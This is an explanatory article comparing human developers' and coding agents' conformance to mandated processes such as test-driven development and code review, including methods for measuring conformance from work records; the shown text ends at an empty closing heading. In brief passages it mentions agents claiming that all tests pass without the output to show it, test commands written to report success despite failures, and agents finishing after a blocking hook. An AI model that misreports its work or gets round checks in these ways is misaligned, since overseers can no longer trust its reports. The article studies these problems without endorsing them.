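# Do Human Developers Follow Mandated Engineering Processes Better Than Coding Agents?

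## What a mandated process is and what a fair comparison needs

A mandated process is a way of working that a software team or project requires rather than merely recommends. Typical mandates are to write a test before the code it tests, have a colleague read every change, or run the automatic checks before submitting anything. For decades only people worked under such rules. Teams now also give programming tasks to coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands, and want them to follow the rules too. Agents often break the rules, but people sometimes do as well, so an agent's record is hard to interpret without a human record to compare it with.

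Conformance is the measured agreement between the process a team prescribes and the work it does. Fucci, Turhan and Oivo (2014), in *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development*, take an informal definition from Sørumgård, who compared the process a team carries out with the one it believes it carries out. A violation is a case where a rule applied and the worker did not follow it, whatever the reason, including forgetting the rule or never having read it. The human baseline is the conformance rate of human developers, against which agents are compared. An adherence target is the rate a team decides to require.

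### One change, from first edit to merge

Suppose a developer has to fix a function that gets leap years wrong. On GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, the developer usually starts by creating a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged. The developer edits the function there and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded step with a short message. GitHub advises putting one complete change in each commit, so that a team can undo the leap-year fix later without losing anything else. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the main code. Many projects run continuous integration (CI) at this point, in which a server builds the software and tests every submitted change, and the pull request shows any check that failed. Reviewers comment, and the developer pushes further commits in reply. Once somebody approves the change, it is merged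 into the main code.

A team can mandate any of these steps. If it mandates test-driven development (TDD), the developer has to write a test that fails on a leap year, write the code that makes the test pass, tidy the code, and continue in short cycles like this. The rule concerns the order of the work, so a developer who fixes the function first and adds the test ten minutes later may break it and still submit exactly the same files.

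Review mandates vary. GitHub notes only that some repositories require an approving review. Google's book on its engineering practice describes review as one of the few processes the company imposes on every engineer, for almost every change, however small. An author there sends the change to a reviewer, answers comments with new versions, and can commit the code only after another engineer marks it "looks good to me". The change also needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone with a company qualification in the style of the programming language. If the author holds both roles, one colleague's approval is enough. Review coverage, the share of merged changes that somebody other than the author reviewed, is the same whether one person or three reviewed each change.

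### Coding agents and the rules engineers write for them

A coding agent can take the leap-year task through all the same stages. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop of turns. In each turn, the software around the model sends it a request, and the model answers with text or a call to a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and starts the next turn. The harness is this software, together with the tools, instructions and limits it gives the model. The trajectory is the full record of messages, edits and commands.

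Projects put their standing instructions for agents in a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories. Their content analysis found test procedures in 75.9% of files and security requirements in 14.8%.

The model receives much other text along with the context file. When Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 agent releases sent to its model, almost all of the text came from the agent's vendor, and the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of each agent's latest request. Their test prompt was only 21 characters long, which exaggerates the effect, but a prompt a hundred times longer would still make up only about 7% of the smallest of those requests. For a long run of releases, the harness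 Claude Code instructed its model to add no comments unless the user asked for them; more recent releases instruct the model to match the existing density of comments. A project rule that every function must have a comment would have directly contradicted the earlier instruction. Because the vendor's text can change between releases, naming the model does not fully specify the conditions of a test.

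*From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at what engineers ask of agents. The team collected 91 rule files, each from a different project, in the codebase of one large technology company. Two researchers analysed 15 files by hand and identified 15 desired behaviours under four expectations: adhere to standards and processes, ensure code quality and reliability, solve problems effectively, and collaborate with the user. A language model then labelled the remaining files. In a check of 95 rules, 94.4% of its labels were right, and it caught 91.2% of the labels it should have applied. Those rules were about 7.2% of the total, so the whole collection holds roughly 1,300 rules, or 14 per file.

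Many of them describe the code itself, such as how to name things or order imports, but process rules appear under every heading. In one file, the agent must run the unit tests after finishing any change and keep working until they pass. In another, it must make sure the test builds before going further, and in a third, it must add an entry to a "lessons learned" file after every task. These are added-step rules, which require something extra. Restraint rules require the worker to stop, decline or hand over. In one procedure, the agent may define an experiment flag only with a placeholder, and must then ask the user to run the command that assigns the real identifier.

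The collection shows what engineers at one company wanted badly enough to write down. It doesn't measure whether the agents complied, and it probably overrepresents things agents got wrong, because few people bother to write a rule for something the agent already does.

Dong and colleagues also asked 15 experienced engineers at the company to compare agents with junior developers. The engineers held both to much the same standards, but they expected a junior to learn the team's unwritten habits from code review and senior colleagues, and an agent to improve only when the user improved its instructions. One complained that the agent kept reintroducing a bug after the engineer had fixed it. Some of what human developers follow is therefore unwritten, which makes it hard to test an agent on it.

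### Four situations that look alike

"Developers write tests first" and "agents run the tests" are sentences that can describe four different situations.

| Situation | A person | An agent | What a percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker may choose the practice | Writes tests first out of habit | Runs the tests though no instruction mentions them | Adoption |
| The worker reports the practice | Ticks "we review everything" in a survey | Ends with a message that all tests pass | Belief, memory or candour |
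| Somebody tells the worker to use it | Reads the rule in the contributing guide | Receives the rule in AGENTS.md | Conformance to an advisory rule |
| A gate enforces it | Cannot merge without an approval | Cannot finish until a script passes | The reach of the gate, and the ways round it |

An advisory rule exists only as text, so a worker can ignore it and keep working. A gate is a technical check that blocks the work until the worker meets the rule. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation, which describes instructions in CLAUDE.md as "advisory" and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, as "deterministic". Google's review rule combines the two. Engineers know they must get a review, and the system blocks them from committing until they have one.

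Only the third situation involves conformance in the sense needed to compare workers. Developers cannot violate an optional practice, so a low rate of TDD among developers at large does not show disobedience. Self-reports may also misstate what developers did. Fucci and colleagues point out that studies of TDD have often not established whether developers really followed the cycle, and a survey provides even less direct evidence. Agents' reports deserve the same caution, and Anthropic advises users to ask for the test output instead of accepting a statement that the tests passed.

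Compliance figures are easiest to misuse when software enforces the rule. Suppose a company's server rejects unreviewed changes, so its records show a review on 99% of merged changes, while an agent with only a written instruction to request review does so in 60% of its runs. The 99% results from a server setting, so the 39-point gap isn't evidence that people are more disciplined. The agent would score about as well behind the same server, and nobody can tell from these figures what the people would do without it.

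Gates also let some violations through, which is why such figures fall short of 100%. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the restrictions do not apply to a repository's administrators by default, and a required check satisfies the rule even when its status is "skipped". Claude Code lets the agent finish after a hook has blocked it eight times in a row. The violations that remain behind a gate are therefore unrepresentative and provide little evidence of how the same workers treat a rule that is only text.

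### What a fair comparison would hold constant

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and machines the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that both should face the same individual trials, with enough human participants to support the statistics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also proposes a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. A comparison of how well people and agents follow process rules needs working developers instead, because most adults in such a sample have presumably never opened a pull request.

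A fair comparison would have to hold five things constant: the rule, the task, how the worker learns of the rule, whether anyone is watching, and what counts as a violation.

Keeping the rule constant is hard. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, put one rule into context files in four wordings, and one model's compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6% across them. Projects can also contradict themselves. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from different instruction files and found divergent guidance in 16.1% of them. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md prescribes one tool for checking the format of JavaScript and CLAUDE.md prescribes another. Two agents on that project can be under different rules, and a person who reads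 both files has to guess which tool to use.

The rule must apply to the task, and the task should be equally long and difficult for the human and the agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) distinguishes compliance in controlled benchmark tasks from compliance in real commits. If an agent's figure comes from benchmark tasks and the human figure comes from real commits, the comparison varies the task as well as who did the work.

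Perhaps the hardest condition to match is how the worker learns of the rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source repositories that have rules about AI contributions. When the harness did not load the relevant file automatically, agents opened it in 3.5% of runs. The researchers say a human contributor would usually look there, but they did not measure this. They also varied the help, giving agents nothing, a one-sentence reminder that a policy exists, the rule itself in the context file, or a message after the run naming the broken clause. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which fits this case. An agent that breaks a rule it never loaded has performed badly, but the run does not show whether it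 would have followed the rule had it seen it.

There are two defensible ways to set up the comparison. A researcher can give the developer and the agent the same page of rules, which tests whether they follow rules separately from whether they can find them. Or the researcher can study both as they normally work, with the developer having learned from months of review comments and the agent using its context file, which is closer to what a team will get in practice. The two designs could easily produce different winners, so a result is hard to interpret if the study doesn't make clear which one it used.

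Being observed affects how closely people follow a process. Google's book argues that without review many engineers would naturally cut corners, and that expecting a reviewer makes authors tidy a change before sending it. A human compliance rate from a team with strict review therefore partly reflects the review itself. An agent's trajectory is recorded in any case, so the nearest equivalent is whether its instructions or environment reveal that its work will be checked. Oversight also varies in quality. Anthropic remarks that by the tenth permission request a user is just clicking through.

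Finally, a fair comparison must count compliance the same way for humans and agents. Tsuchida and colleagues counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed met the rule. If a worker gets each function right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the compliance rate is 95% per function but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, per session of five functions. Yang and colleagues were lenient about tests, accepting a required check that ran and failed, but strict about refusals, which counted only if the agent gave the project's policy as its reason. They also ruled against the agent whenever the evidence was uncertain. Their results would not be directly comparable with those of a study of human developers that accepted only passing test runs.

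### Three questions instead of one

Whether people follow mandated processes better than agents is three questions, which may have different answers. The first is who violates a rule more often. Answering it requires comparing violation rates, both calculated over the cases in which that rule applied.

Another question is whether humans and agents violate the process in different ways. Two workers can both conform 80% of the time while one skips the tests before deadlines and the other skips them whenever the rule is in a file it has not opened. Telling them apart requires a record of the circumstances of each violation.

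Comparing how well humans and agents respond to correction requires measuring compliance before and after somebody points out a violation. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, each of the four agents ran the required checks after one corrective message in at least 84% of the cases where it had skipped them, but none withdrew a banned contribution in more than about 23% of cases. The message arrived in the same session as the mistake. A reviewer who corrects a junior developer hopes the developer will still apply the lesson next month, so an equal test for agents would need a later task in which nobody repeats the correction.

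## How conformance is measured from records of work

Asking people whether they followed a process is easy but unreliable. *Besouro* (Pedroso, 2011), a master's thesis on measuring test-driven development (TDD), describes an experiment in which a researcher periodically asked participants whether they were still following the method, and they always said yes. In another experiment, the researchers had to discard participants who reported following TDD but had not written a single test. With a record of the work, researchers don't have to rely on such answers, but someone still has to decide what in the record counts as following the process.

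Sørumgård defined conformance as agreement between the actual process and the one a team believes it follows, but this definition does not specify how to calculate that agreement. According to Fucci and colleagues (2014), Sørumgård said that measuring conformance requires a model that defines the process, a measurement based on that model, an alternative measurement, and guidelines for changing the process. Researchers have since calculated conformance in several ways.

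### Counting missed and extra steps

Cook and Wolf, in *Software Process Validation*, treat a process as a sequence of events, such as checking out a file, building the program or running a test. The model allows certain sequences, and the record contains the sequence that took place. To compare them, Cook and Wolf use a string distance, the kind of measure a spelling corrector uses to find the dictionary word closest to a typing error. They look for the cheapest set of insertions and deletions that would turn the recorded sequence into one the model allows. An insertion represents a step the worker missed, and a deletion represents an extra step. The simpler of their two formulas is:

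distance = (weight of a missed step × missed steps + weight of an extra step × extra steps) / (larger weight × recorded events)

A distance of 0 means perfect agreement. As a rule of thumb, Cook and Wolf regard a distance below 0.2 as a strong correspondence and one above 0.5 as weak. In one of their examples, a record of ten events lacks three steps that the model requires, so with equal weights the distance is 0.30. A record with one missed step and two extra ones also gets 0.30. If a missed step weighs four times as much as an extra one, the second record's distance falls to 0.15 and the first stays at 0.30. Their other formula penalises consecutive omissions more heavily than scattered ones. The penalty for a run of b steps is e^(k(b−1)), where k is usually between 1 and 3.

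For Cook and Wolf, a large distance may mean that the worker is at fault or that the model describes a process nobody should be following.

### Automata that recognise test-driven development

*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) used records from plug-ins that 2,443 developers had installed in their IDEs, the programs in which they edit, run and test code. The plug-ins recorded each period of typing and each test run with its result. They classified a file as test code if it used a testing framework or had "test" in its name or path, and treated all other code as production code, which does the program's job. To look for TDD, the researchers kept only the typing and test runs and ordered them by time within each working session.

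They then compared each sequence with an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event. A sequence matches if its events trace a path along the arrows from start to finish. The strict automaton requires this path:

1. The tests pass.
2. The developer edits a test.
3. The tests fail.
4. The developer edits production code.
5. The tests pass, and the next cycle can begin.

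Beller and colleagues found this hard to follow in practice. A test for a class that does not exist yet won't compile, so the developer has to write some production code before the test can run and fail. Developers also often know a result without running anything, such as when they fixed the test the day before. The researchers therefore defined a lenient automaton that allows for these cases. For example, a cycle can begin with an edit to a test, without a passing run first.

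A third automaton covers refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. It treats edits to tests and production code alike, but the tests must pass at the end. The developer's score is the share of the sequence that matches, including any refactoring.

### Episodes in Zorro and Besouro

Zorro, a tool from the University of Hawaii, divides the record of work into episodes before judging it. Kou explains in *Studying Micro-Processes in Software Development Stream* that each episode spans the time from one successful test run to the next. A set of rules classifies the episode by the order of its events and by changes in the number of methods, statements and tests. Pedroso later rebuilt Zorro as Besouro, a plug-in for the Eclipse IDE.

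*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) lists the patterns used to classify episodes of work. An episode is test-first if the developer creates a test, then writes production code, and the tests pass, whether or not a test failed along the way. It is test-last if the developer wrote the code before the test. It is refactoring if an edit reduces the number of methods or statements, and "production" if an edit adds code with no new test. It is a test addition if a new test passes without any change to the production code.

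The tools differ in which episodes they count as conforming to TDD. Zorro always counts test-first episodes and never counts test-last or very long ones. It counts any other episode only if a neighbouring episode conforms, and an episode counted this way can in turn qualify its own neighbours. Its score is the percentage of time the developer spent in conforming episodes. Pedroso objected that this makes an episode's classification depend on the episodes around it. His own rule always counts refactoring, test additions and plain re-runs of the tests as conforming, and never counts production episodes. He constructed a sequence of equally long episodes that scores 20% under Zorro's rule and 80% under his.

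In 2014, Fucci and colleagues calculated conformance from Besouro's output with this formula:

CONF = (TDD episodes / all episodes) × 100

Their 2016 study used a narrower score, SEQ, which has only test-first episodes in the numerator. Developers who frequently refactor get lower SEQ scores, although refactoring is part of TDD.

The tools' accuracy in labelling episodes is less certain than the published figures suggest. Kou and Johnson (2006), in *Automated Recognition of Low-Level Process*, reported that Zorro recognised 89% of episodes correctly in a pilot study. Fucci and colleagues (2014) give 89% for a university setting and 85% for an industrial one, and say both figures came from comparisons with video recordings. Pedroso, however, describes the 89% as the share of episodes where the programmers agreed with the label. For Besouro, Fucci and colleagues give "up to 97%", which appears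 to be Zorro's 89% plus the improvement of about 8% that Pedroso estimated from a pilot with ten volunteers.

A team could not use a tool with this error rate to confirm that it meets a strict target such as 95% adherence. If 11% of labels are wrong and every wrong label reverses the verdict, a developer who follows TDD perfectly scores 89%. The actual score would probably be higher, because some wrong labels would not change the verdict.

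### The same ten events under each method

Suppose the developer with the leap-year bug produces the ten events below in a session. The first eight are two TDD cycles. Then the developer adds a second function, which counts the days in a year, without writing a test for it. The two automaton columns cover only the cycle of testing and coding, not refactoring.

| Event | Strict automaton | Lenient automaton | Episode in Besouro |
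|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds a test for 2024 | No match | Match | Test-first |
| 2. Tests fail | No match | Match | Test-first |
| 3. Edits the leap-year function | No match | Match | Test-first |
| 4. Tests pass | Match | Match | Test-first |
| 5. Adds a test for 1900 | Match | Match | Test-first |
| 6. Tests fail | Match | Match | Test-first |
| 7. Edits the leap-year function | Match | Match | Test-first |
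| 8. Tests pass | Match | Match | Test-first |
| 9. Adds the days-in-year function | No match | No match | Production |
| 10. Tests pass | No match | No match | Production |
| Score | 5 of 10 events, 50% | 8 of 10 events, 80% | 2 of 3 episodes, 67% |

The strict automaton rejects the first cycle because the developer did not run the tests before starting. Zorro's rule gives a score of 100% because the untested function comes right after a test-first episode, so it counts as conforming. The automaton scores could also rise, because events 9 and 10 look just like refactoring in a record of typing and test runs. If the refactoring automaton accepts them, the strict score becomes 70% and the lenient score becomes 100%.

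Measured against the strict cycle, the record has a Cook and Wolf distance of 0.30, because it misses three steps in ten events. It lacks a passing run at the start, and a test and a failing run before the days-in-year function.

If a manager who cares about omissions makes a missed step weigh four times as much as an extra one, the correction with the lowest total weight is to delete events 1 to 3 and 9 to 10 as extra work instead of inserting the missing steps. The distance then falls to 5 / (4 × 10) = 0.125, which counts as a strong correspondence. The untested function is now treated as extra work, even though the weights were meant to penalise omissions. Cook and Wolf point out that the weights affect which permitted sequence is closest.

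So one piece of work can score 50%, 67%, 80% or 100% even when every tool works correctly. If one study reports 80% for people and another reports 50% for agents, the choice of method could account for the whole gap. In *Besouro*, Becker, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) attribute much of the difficulty in confirming TDD's benefits to the lack of a rigorous definition. In the 2016 study, Fucci and colleagues first tried to combine their measures into a single compliance score. Three experts rated each participant's record, and the researchers looked for a formula that would reproduce the ratings. They eventually gave up and analysed the order of steps, the length of cycles, their regularity and the amount of refactoring separately.

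### Scoring an agent's trajectory

An agent's trajectory is already an ordered list of events, so a researcher could apply an automaton or an episode rule to it directly. For simpler mandates, a mechanical check is enough: a script that searches the trajectory or the finished files for evidence. If the rule is to run the tests after the last change, the script finds the last edit, looks for a test command after it, and reads the exit status, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. This check takes little computation and gives the same result every time.

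A script can also give wrong results in cases its author did not foresee. The agent may start the tests through a project script with an unfamiliar name, and the checking script then reports a violation that did not happen. The agent may change a file with a shell command instead of the editing tool, so the checking script records the last edit as earlier than it was. The agent may also run only one test file out of forty, or write the command so that it reports success even when the tests fail. Even with a perfect script, somebody has to decide whether a failing test run satisfies the rule, and Yang and colleagues decided that it did.

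Scripts are little help in checking rules such as "write meaningful tests" or "ask the user if the request is ambiguous". A researcher can instead give a second language model the rule and the trajectory and ask whether the agent complied. This judge can recognize that an unfamiliar script runs the tests, or that a question to the user was irrelevant. But it may miss one command in a very long record, or accept the agent's closing statement that all tests pass. Its verdict may also change with the wording of the question.

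Researchers can test a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels on a sample of the same cases, as Dong and colleagues did for the model that sorted their rule files. Overall accuracy is not enough when violations are rare. If agents break a rule in 5% of runs, a judge that labels every run "followed" is right 95% of the time but never finds a violation.

Records of human work usually contain less than an agent's trajectory does. Beller and colleagues excluded manual testing and tests that developers ran on the command line or on a CI server. A developer who always tests in a separate terminal window would appear in their data as someone who never tests. An agent's harness would log the same command, so the agent would score higher for identical habits.

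### Faults common to all the methods

A conformance percentage depends on what the denominator counts. Suppose the first two episodes in the invented trace took five minutes each and the last took twenty. Besouro's labels give 67% if each episode counts once, but 33% if the score is a share of time, as in Zorro. The denominator should also leave out cases where the rule did not apply. *Are Developers Complying with the Process*, a study of 14 students on a five-day programming project, started with a rule that every Java file should have a test. Its check reported violations for interfaces, which only declare functions and contain nothing to test, until the rule was corrected.

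Some steps leave no trace in the submitted files. For example, running a linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes, changes nothing if the code is already clean. A researcher can tell from the files whether the code would pass the linter, but not whether the developer ran it. A careful developer who never runs it therefore looks compliant, while one who runs it and then makes a careless last edit does not. An agent's trajectory includes the command itself, so researchers applying the same rule may measure an outcome for people and an action for agents.

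Records of work can also fail to show the order in which developers completed steps. Zazworka and colleagues checked whether each test file entered the version history before the code it tested, but they acknowledge that developers could have written the code first and submitted both files together. True conformance may therefore have been lower than they measured.

A check can also pass because it had nothing to examine. An agent that adds no functions satisfies any rule that applies to each new function, and some test commands report success when there are no tests to run. These cases inflate the score unless a study counts them separately.

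Weak criteria have a similar effect. Zazworka and colleagues looked for missing refactoring mainly by checking whether a team had reported none during the whole project or had left large refactorings to a single stage. Both teams reported some, and the check found no violations. But in an anonymous questionnaire, three of the 14 developers said they had never refactored, and four said they had done so once. The check worked at team level, so refactoring by a few members was enough for a team to pass.

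Workers can follow a rule in form and miss its purpose. Zazworka and colleagues distinguish the order of the steps from how well developers carry them out, and for TDD they also required the tests to exercise at least 70% of the lines and branches of the code. That threshold catches missing tests better than tests that check too little. Suppose the developer's test for 2024 checks only that the leap-year function returns something. It fails while the function does not exist, passes once the function returns any value, and exercises the code. The automata and the episode rules would accept the cycle, although the test could never detect a wrong answer.

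Being watched can raise a developer's conformance score (the Hawthorne effect). Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their 2014 results, since researchers observed the students throughout. Zazworka and colleagues relied mostly on data that the version-control system collects anyway, partly to avoid this problem. The plug-ins of Beller and colleagues ran in the background, but developers had chosen to install them, and one showed its users how much they tested and how often they followed TDD. The researchers had advertised that plug-in to people interested in testing, so its users probably test more than developers in general.

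## How often human developers keep to test-driven development

In ordinary work, very few developers follow TDD, even loosely. Beller and colleagues recorded 161 developer-years of work by 2,443 people in Eclipse, IntelliJ, Android Studio and Visual Studio. Only 43 people, or 1.7%, ever produced a sequence that matched the strict automaton, and 136, or 5.6%, produced one that matched the lenient automaton, which allows some skipped test runs.

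These percentages overstate adherence because they include anyone who matched once. Of the 43 strict followers, 35 used TDD in less than 5% of their work, and only one used it in more than 20%. Of the 136 lenient followers, 16 used it in more than 20% of their work, and 92 in 10% or less. The developer with the highest rate reached 69% in one session but did not use TDD in most of the others.

Most developers in the sample never ran a test in the editor, so they could not have matched a TDD pattern. In projects with runnable tests, developers ran at least one in only 8% of sessions. Strict TDD appeared in 2.2% of the sessions with a test run, or roughly 100 of all 77,110 recorded sessions. Among developers who ran tests, 11.8% followed strict TDD and 37% followed lenient TDD at least once.

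Developers who submitted fewer sessions also had less opportunity to show TDD. To correct for this, Beller and colleagues took the 181 most active contributors and drew 88 sessions at random from each. In this sample, 6% showed strict TDD and 22% showed lenient TDD. Very experienced developers made up 32% of this group but 13% of the full sample, which probably explains part of the rise.

### Claims of TDD and the limits of the editor record

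Users had registered 574 projects as using TDD, and the records showed it in 47 of them, or 8%, although the paper's discussion gives 12%. Either figure casts doubt on self-reports, but it doesn't prove that the other users were wrong about their projects. The plug-in recorded test activity in only 43% of the projects whose users said they had tests written with JUnit, a Java testing framework. Some of those records were probably too short, and some of the testing may have happened elsewhere. If the same 43% applied to the 574 projects, about 247 would have shown any testing, and the 47 that showed TDD would be 19% of those.

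The plug-ins could not record tests that developers ran outside the editor. Eclipse's own developers, for example, sometimes push untested changes to a review tool and let a CI server run the tests. The plug-ins probably missed little TDD this way, because TDD depends on quick results and a server build takes about 20 minutes on average, while half of all test runs in the editor finish within half a second. Tests run from the terminal are a more serious gap, because they return results as quickly as tests run in the editor.

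Other biases, such as recruiting people interested in testing, push the figures up, and Beller and colleagues think the true amount of testing is, if anything, lower than they measured. They may be right about testing inside the editor, but nobody has measured how much TDD takes place in terminals.

Borle and colleagues looked for TDD in project histories instead and, according to Beller and colleagues, could classify only 3.7% of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories as using it. This count does not depend on where developers ran their tests, so it gives some independent support to the low editor figures. But its denominator is also a problem, because many repositories contain no tests at all.

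Estimates of how many projects have tests vary widely. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in 17% of about 82,000 open-source projects, and in only 8% of the very small ones. Kochar and colleagues, whom Beller and colleagues cite, found unit tests in 62% of 20,000 projects. If 17% of repositories have tests, the 3.7% of all repositories becomes about 22% of those with tests, and if 62% do, it becomes 6%. This adjustment is rough because the samples are different, but it gives the same range as the normalised editor sample.

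All of these figures measure adoption rather than conformance, since the developers were mostly free to work as they liked.

### Students who had to use TDD

Conformance looks very different when a teacher requires the practice. In the experiment Fucci and colleagues published in 2014, students at the University of Oulu received 20 hours of hands-on training in unit testing and TDD, then had three hours to program a bowling scorekeeper from 13 short feature descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned some students to TDD and analysed only that group. They discarded five submissions that were empty or would not compile, leaving 22 sets of results from 15 individuals and seven pairs.

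Mean conformance was 78% and the median was 85%. The standard deviation was almost 22 points, so some students' conformance was low even under these conditions.

Fucci and colleagues then tested whether conformance predicted four outcomes. The p-value is the chance of finding a relation at least as strong as the one observed if none exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | p-value | Variation that conformance accounts for |
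|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Share of acceptance checks passed, over delivered features | 0.21 | 7.6% |
| Productivity | Share of the 13 features delivered | 0.80 | 0.3% |
| Number of tests | Tests the unit wrote | 0.39 | 3.6% |
| Coverage | Share of the code that those tests exercise | 0.09 | 12% |

None of the four relations was significant. The researchers also split the units at the median into high- and low-conformance groups and found no significant relation within either.

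A study of 22 units is too small to show that conformance makes no difference. If conformance had a moderate correlation of 0.3 with quality, a study of that size would detect it only about 27% of the time, by the usual approximation. Researchers would need about 85 units for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The observed correlation between TDD conformance and software quality was about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.62. The low end would mean that students who followed TDD more closely produced slightly worse software, while the high end would mean that conformance accounts for more than a third of the differences in quality. The experiment can't rule out either possibility, and Fucci and colleagues name low statistical power as the main threat to their conclusions.

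The quality measure made a relation between conformance and quality even harder to find. A feature counted as delivered only if it passed at least half of its acceptance checks, and quality was an average over delivered features. Every unit scored between 0.78 and 1.0, which left little variation for conformance to explain.

A replication by the same team reached a different conclusion about quality, partly because the researchers used a looser threshold for statistical significance. In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo had 18 students use TDD on much the same task after six three-hour training sessions. Conformance ranged from 15% to 100%, with a mean of 67% and a median of 75.5%. Ten more points of conformance went with about 0.9 more points of quality. The p-value was 0.09, which the researchers counted as a relation because they had set the threshold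 at 0.1 to allow for the small sample. In the earlier experiment, students who conformed more had covered less of their code, also with a p-value of 0.09, but the researchers counted this as no relation because the threshold was 0.05.

### A five-day project with customers

Zazworka and colleagues studied a setting more like a job than three hours on a bowling game. It was a class in Hannover on Extreme Programming (XP), a method that combines TDD with continual refactoring and pair programming. Two teams of seven students each built a real product for a customer over five eight-hour days. The Zeit team made a time-logging system, and the KlaRa team made a tool for assigning exam rooms. The teams spent the first day planning and completed one round of development on each of the other four days.

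The researchers checked whether the test for each new class (a unit of Java code) entered the version history no later than the class. This was true of 9 of 26 classes (35%) for Zeit and 14 of 21 (67%) for KlaRa, or 49% overall. The true rate may be lower, because submission times don't always show which was written first.

Zeit conformed for 27% of its new classes on the first development day and 14% on the second. Before the third, the teachers told the students about the violations and asked them to do better, and conformance rose to 60% and then 67%. These percentages come from few classes, with 4 of 18 conforming before the reminder and 5 of 8 after it. Still, the reminder may have improved this team's conformance more than all the earlier teaching did.

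The students knew they were breaking the rule. In an anonymous questionnaire, none of the 14 said they had always written the test first. Four said they had most of the time, eight said sometimes and two said never. They said they did this because delivering features to the customer mattered more than following the process.

Students in the same course also had to change programming partners with every new story card, which describes one feature. The teachers successfully reshuffled the pairs each morning, but students were responsible for switching during the day. KlaRa's pairs never did, which produced nine violations. Zeit followed the rule for three days, then broke it five times on the last day, when it had more cards to finish.

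### Skipped refactoring and long cycles

A percentage also doesn't show which parts of the process people leave out. In *Results from an Ethnographically-informed Study in the Context of Test Driven Development*, Romano, Fucci and colleagues had an observer watch ten pairs of programmers in person as they worked for about three hours each. Seven pairs were graduate students and three were professionals with one to ten years of experience. All had recently taken a course that covered TDD. They were asked to add a feature to an existing music application that had no tests, which is closer to everyday programming than starting with an empty project.

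The pairs liked writing production code but disliked writing the test first, because they found it hard to specify a result for code that did not exist yet. They usually planned the solution in their heads and then wrote tests to fit the plan. Once the tests passed, they considered the cycle finished and skipped refactoring. One pair agreed that a method needed work but put it off, worried that changing it would break something. When pairs did refactor, they did it in bulk, mostly because the next part of the task forced them to.

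Conformance also tended to fall from one part of the task to the next, and pairs often began coding the next part before finishing the current one. Their test-first episodes lasted 30 minutes on average, compared with the 5 to 10 minutes that TDD's advocates recommend. The professionals came closer, averaging 17 minutes to the students' 41, but they treated refactoring the same way the students did.

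Romano and colleagues also published what Besouro, the plug-in that labels episodes of work, recorded for all ten pairs. These counts make it possible to score the same work in two ways:

| Episode | Professionals | Students | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-first | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Test addition | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Refactoring | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Re-run of tests only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Test-last | 3 | 2 | 5 |
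| Code without a test | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Besouro counts test additions, refactoring and plain re-runs as conforming to TDD, along with test-first episodes. By that rule, 78 of the 84 episodes (93%) conform, but only 26% are test-first. The observer concluded that both students and professionals had applied TDD superficially.

Test additions account for much of the difference. Adding tests to existing code makes sense in an old application that has none, and two pairs began that way to understand the code. But these pairs also often wrote more code than their current test required, and a pair that does this can add the missing tests afterwards and get the same label. A pair can therefore score high on Besouro even if it wrote many of its tests after the code.

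### TDD after five months

A habit learned in a course might fade after the course ends. In *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*, Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021) followed 30 third-year students at the University of Bari. After three training sessions on TDD and some homework, the students used the method on one programming exercise in December 2016 and on a different one in May 2017. Going by those dates, the exercises were just under five months apart.

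The researchers concluded that the students had retained TDD, meaning that they found no significant deterioration. But the level was low both times, although the researchers had told all the students to use TDD. On average, 28% of each student's cycles were test-first in December and 22% in May. The median was 19% in both months, so at least half of the students worked test-first in fewer than one cycle in five.

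The drop from 28% to 22% was not statistically significant, but with 30 students, a real decline of that size could easily go undetected. The exercises also differed between the two dates, so an easier second task could have hidden some forgetting. The nearly identical medians are better evidence that little changed. The students worked in more even cycles the second time.

These scores are far below the 78% from Oulu, in large part because the two studies scored different things. Baldassarre and colleagues counted only test-first cycles, while the Oulu score also gave credit for other kinds of episode. The Bari students spent about another 23% of their cycles on refactoring. Adding those brings the two sessions to about 51% and 46%, before counting test additions or re-runs. The Bari students may also have been less disciplined than the Oulu students.

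The highest figure for professionals comes from a study by Latorre, which Baldassarre and colleagues summarise. Thirty professional developers with no knowledge of TDD took a tutorial, then used the method for a month to build a complex system. They followed the cycle between 80% and 90% of the time. Senior developers reached that level after a few iterations, and juniors took longer. Six months later, three of the developers returned to add a feature and still followed the cycle. That result is encouraging, but three people are far too few to settle the matter.

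### Why the classroom figures are higher

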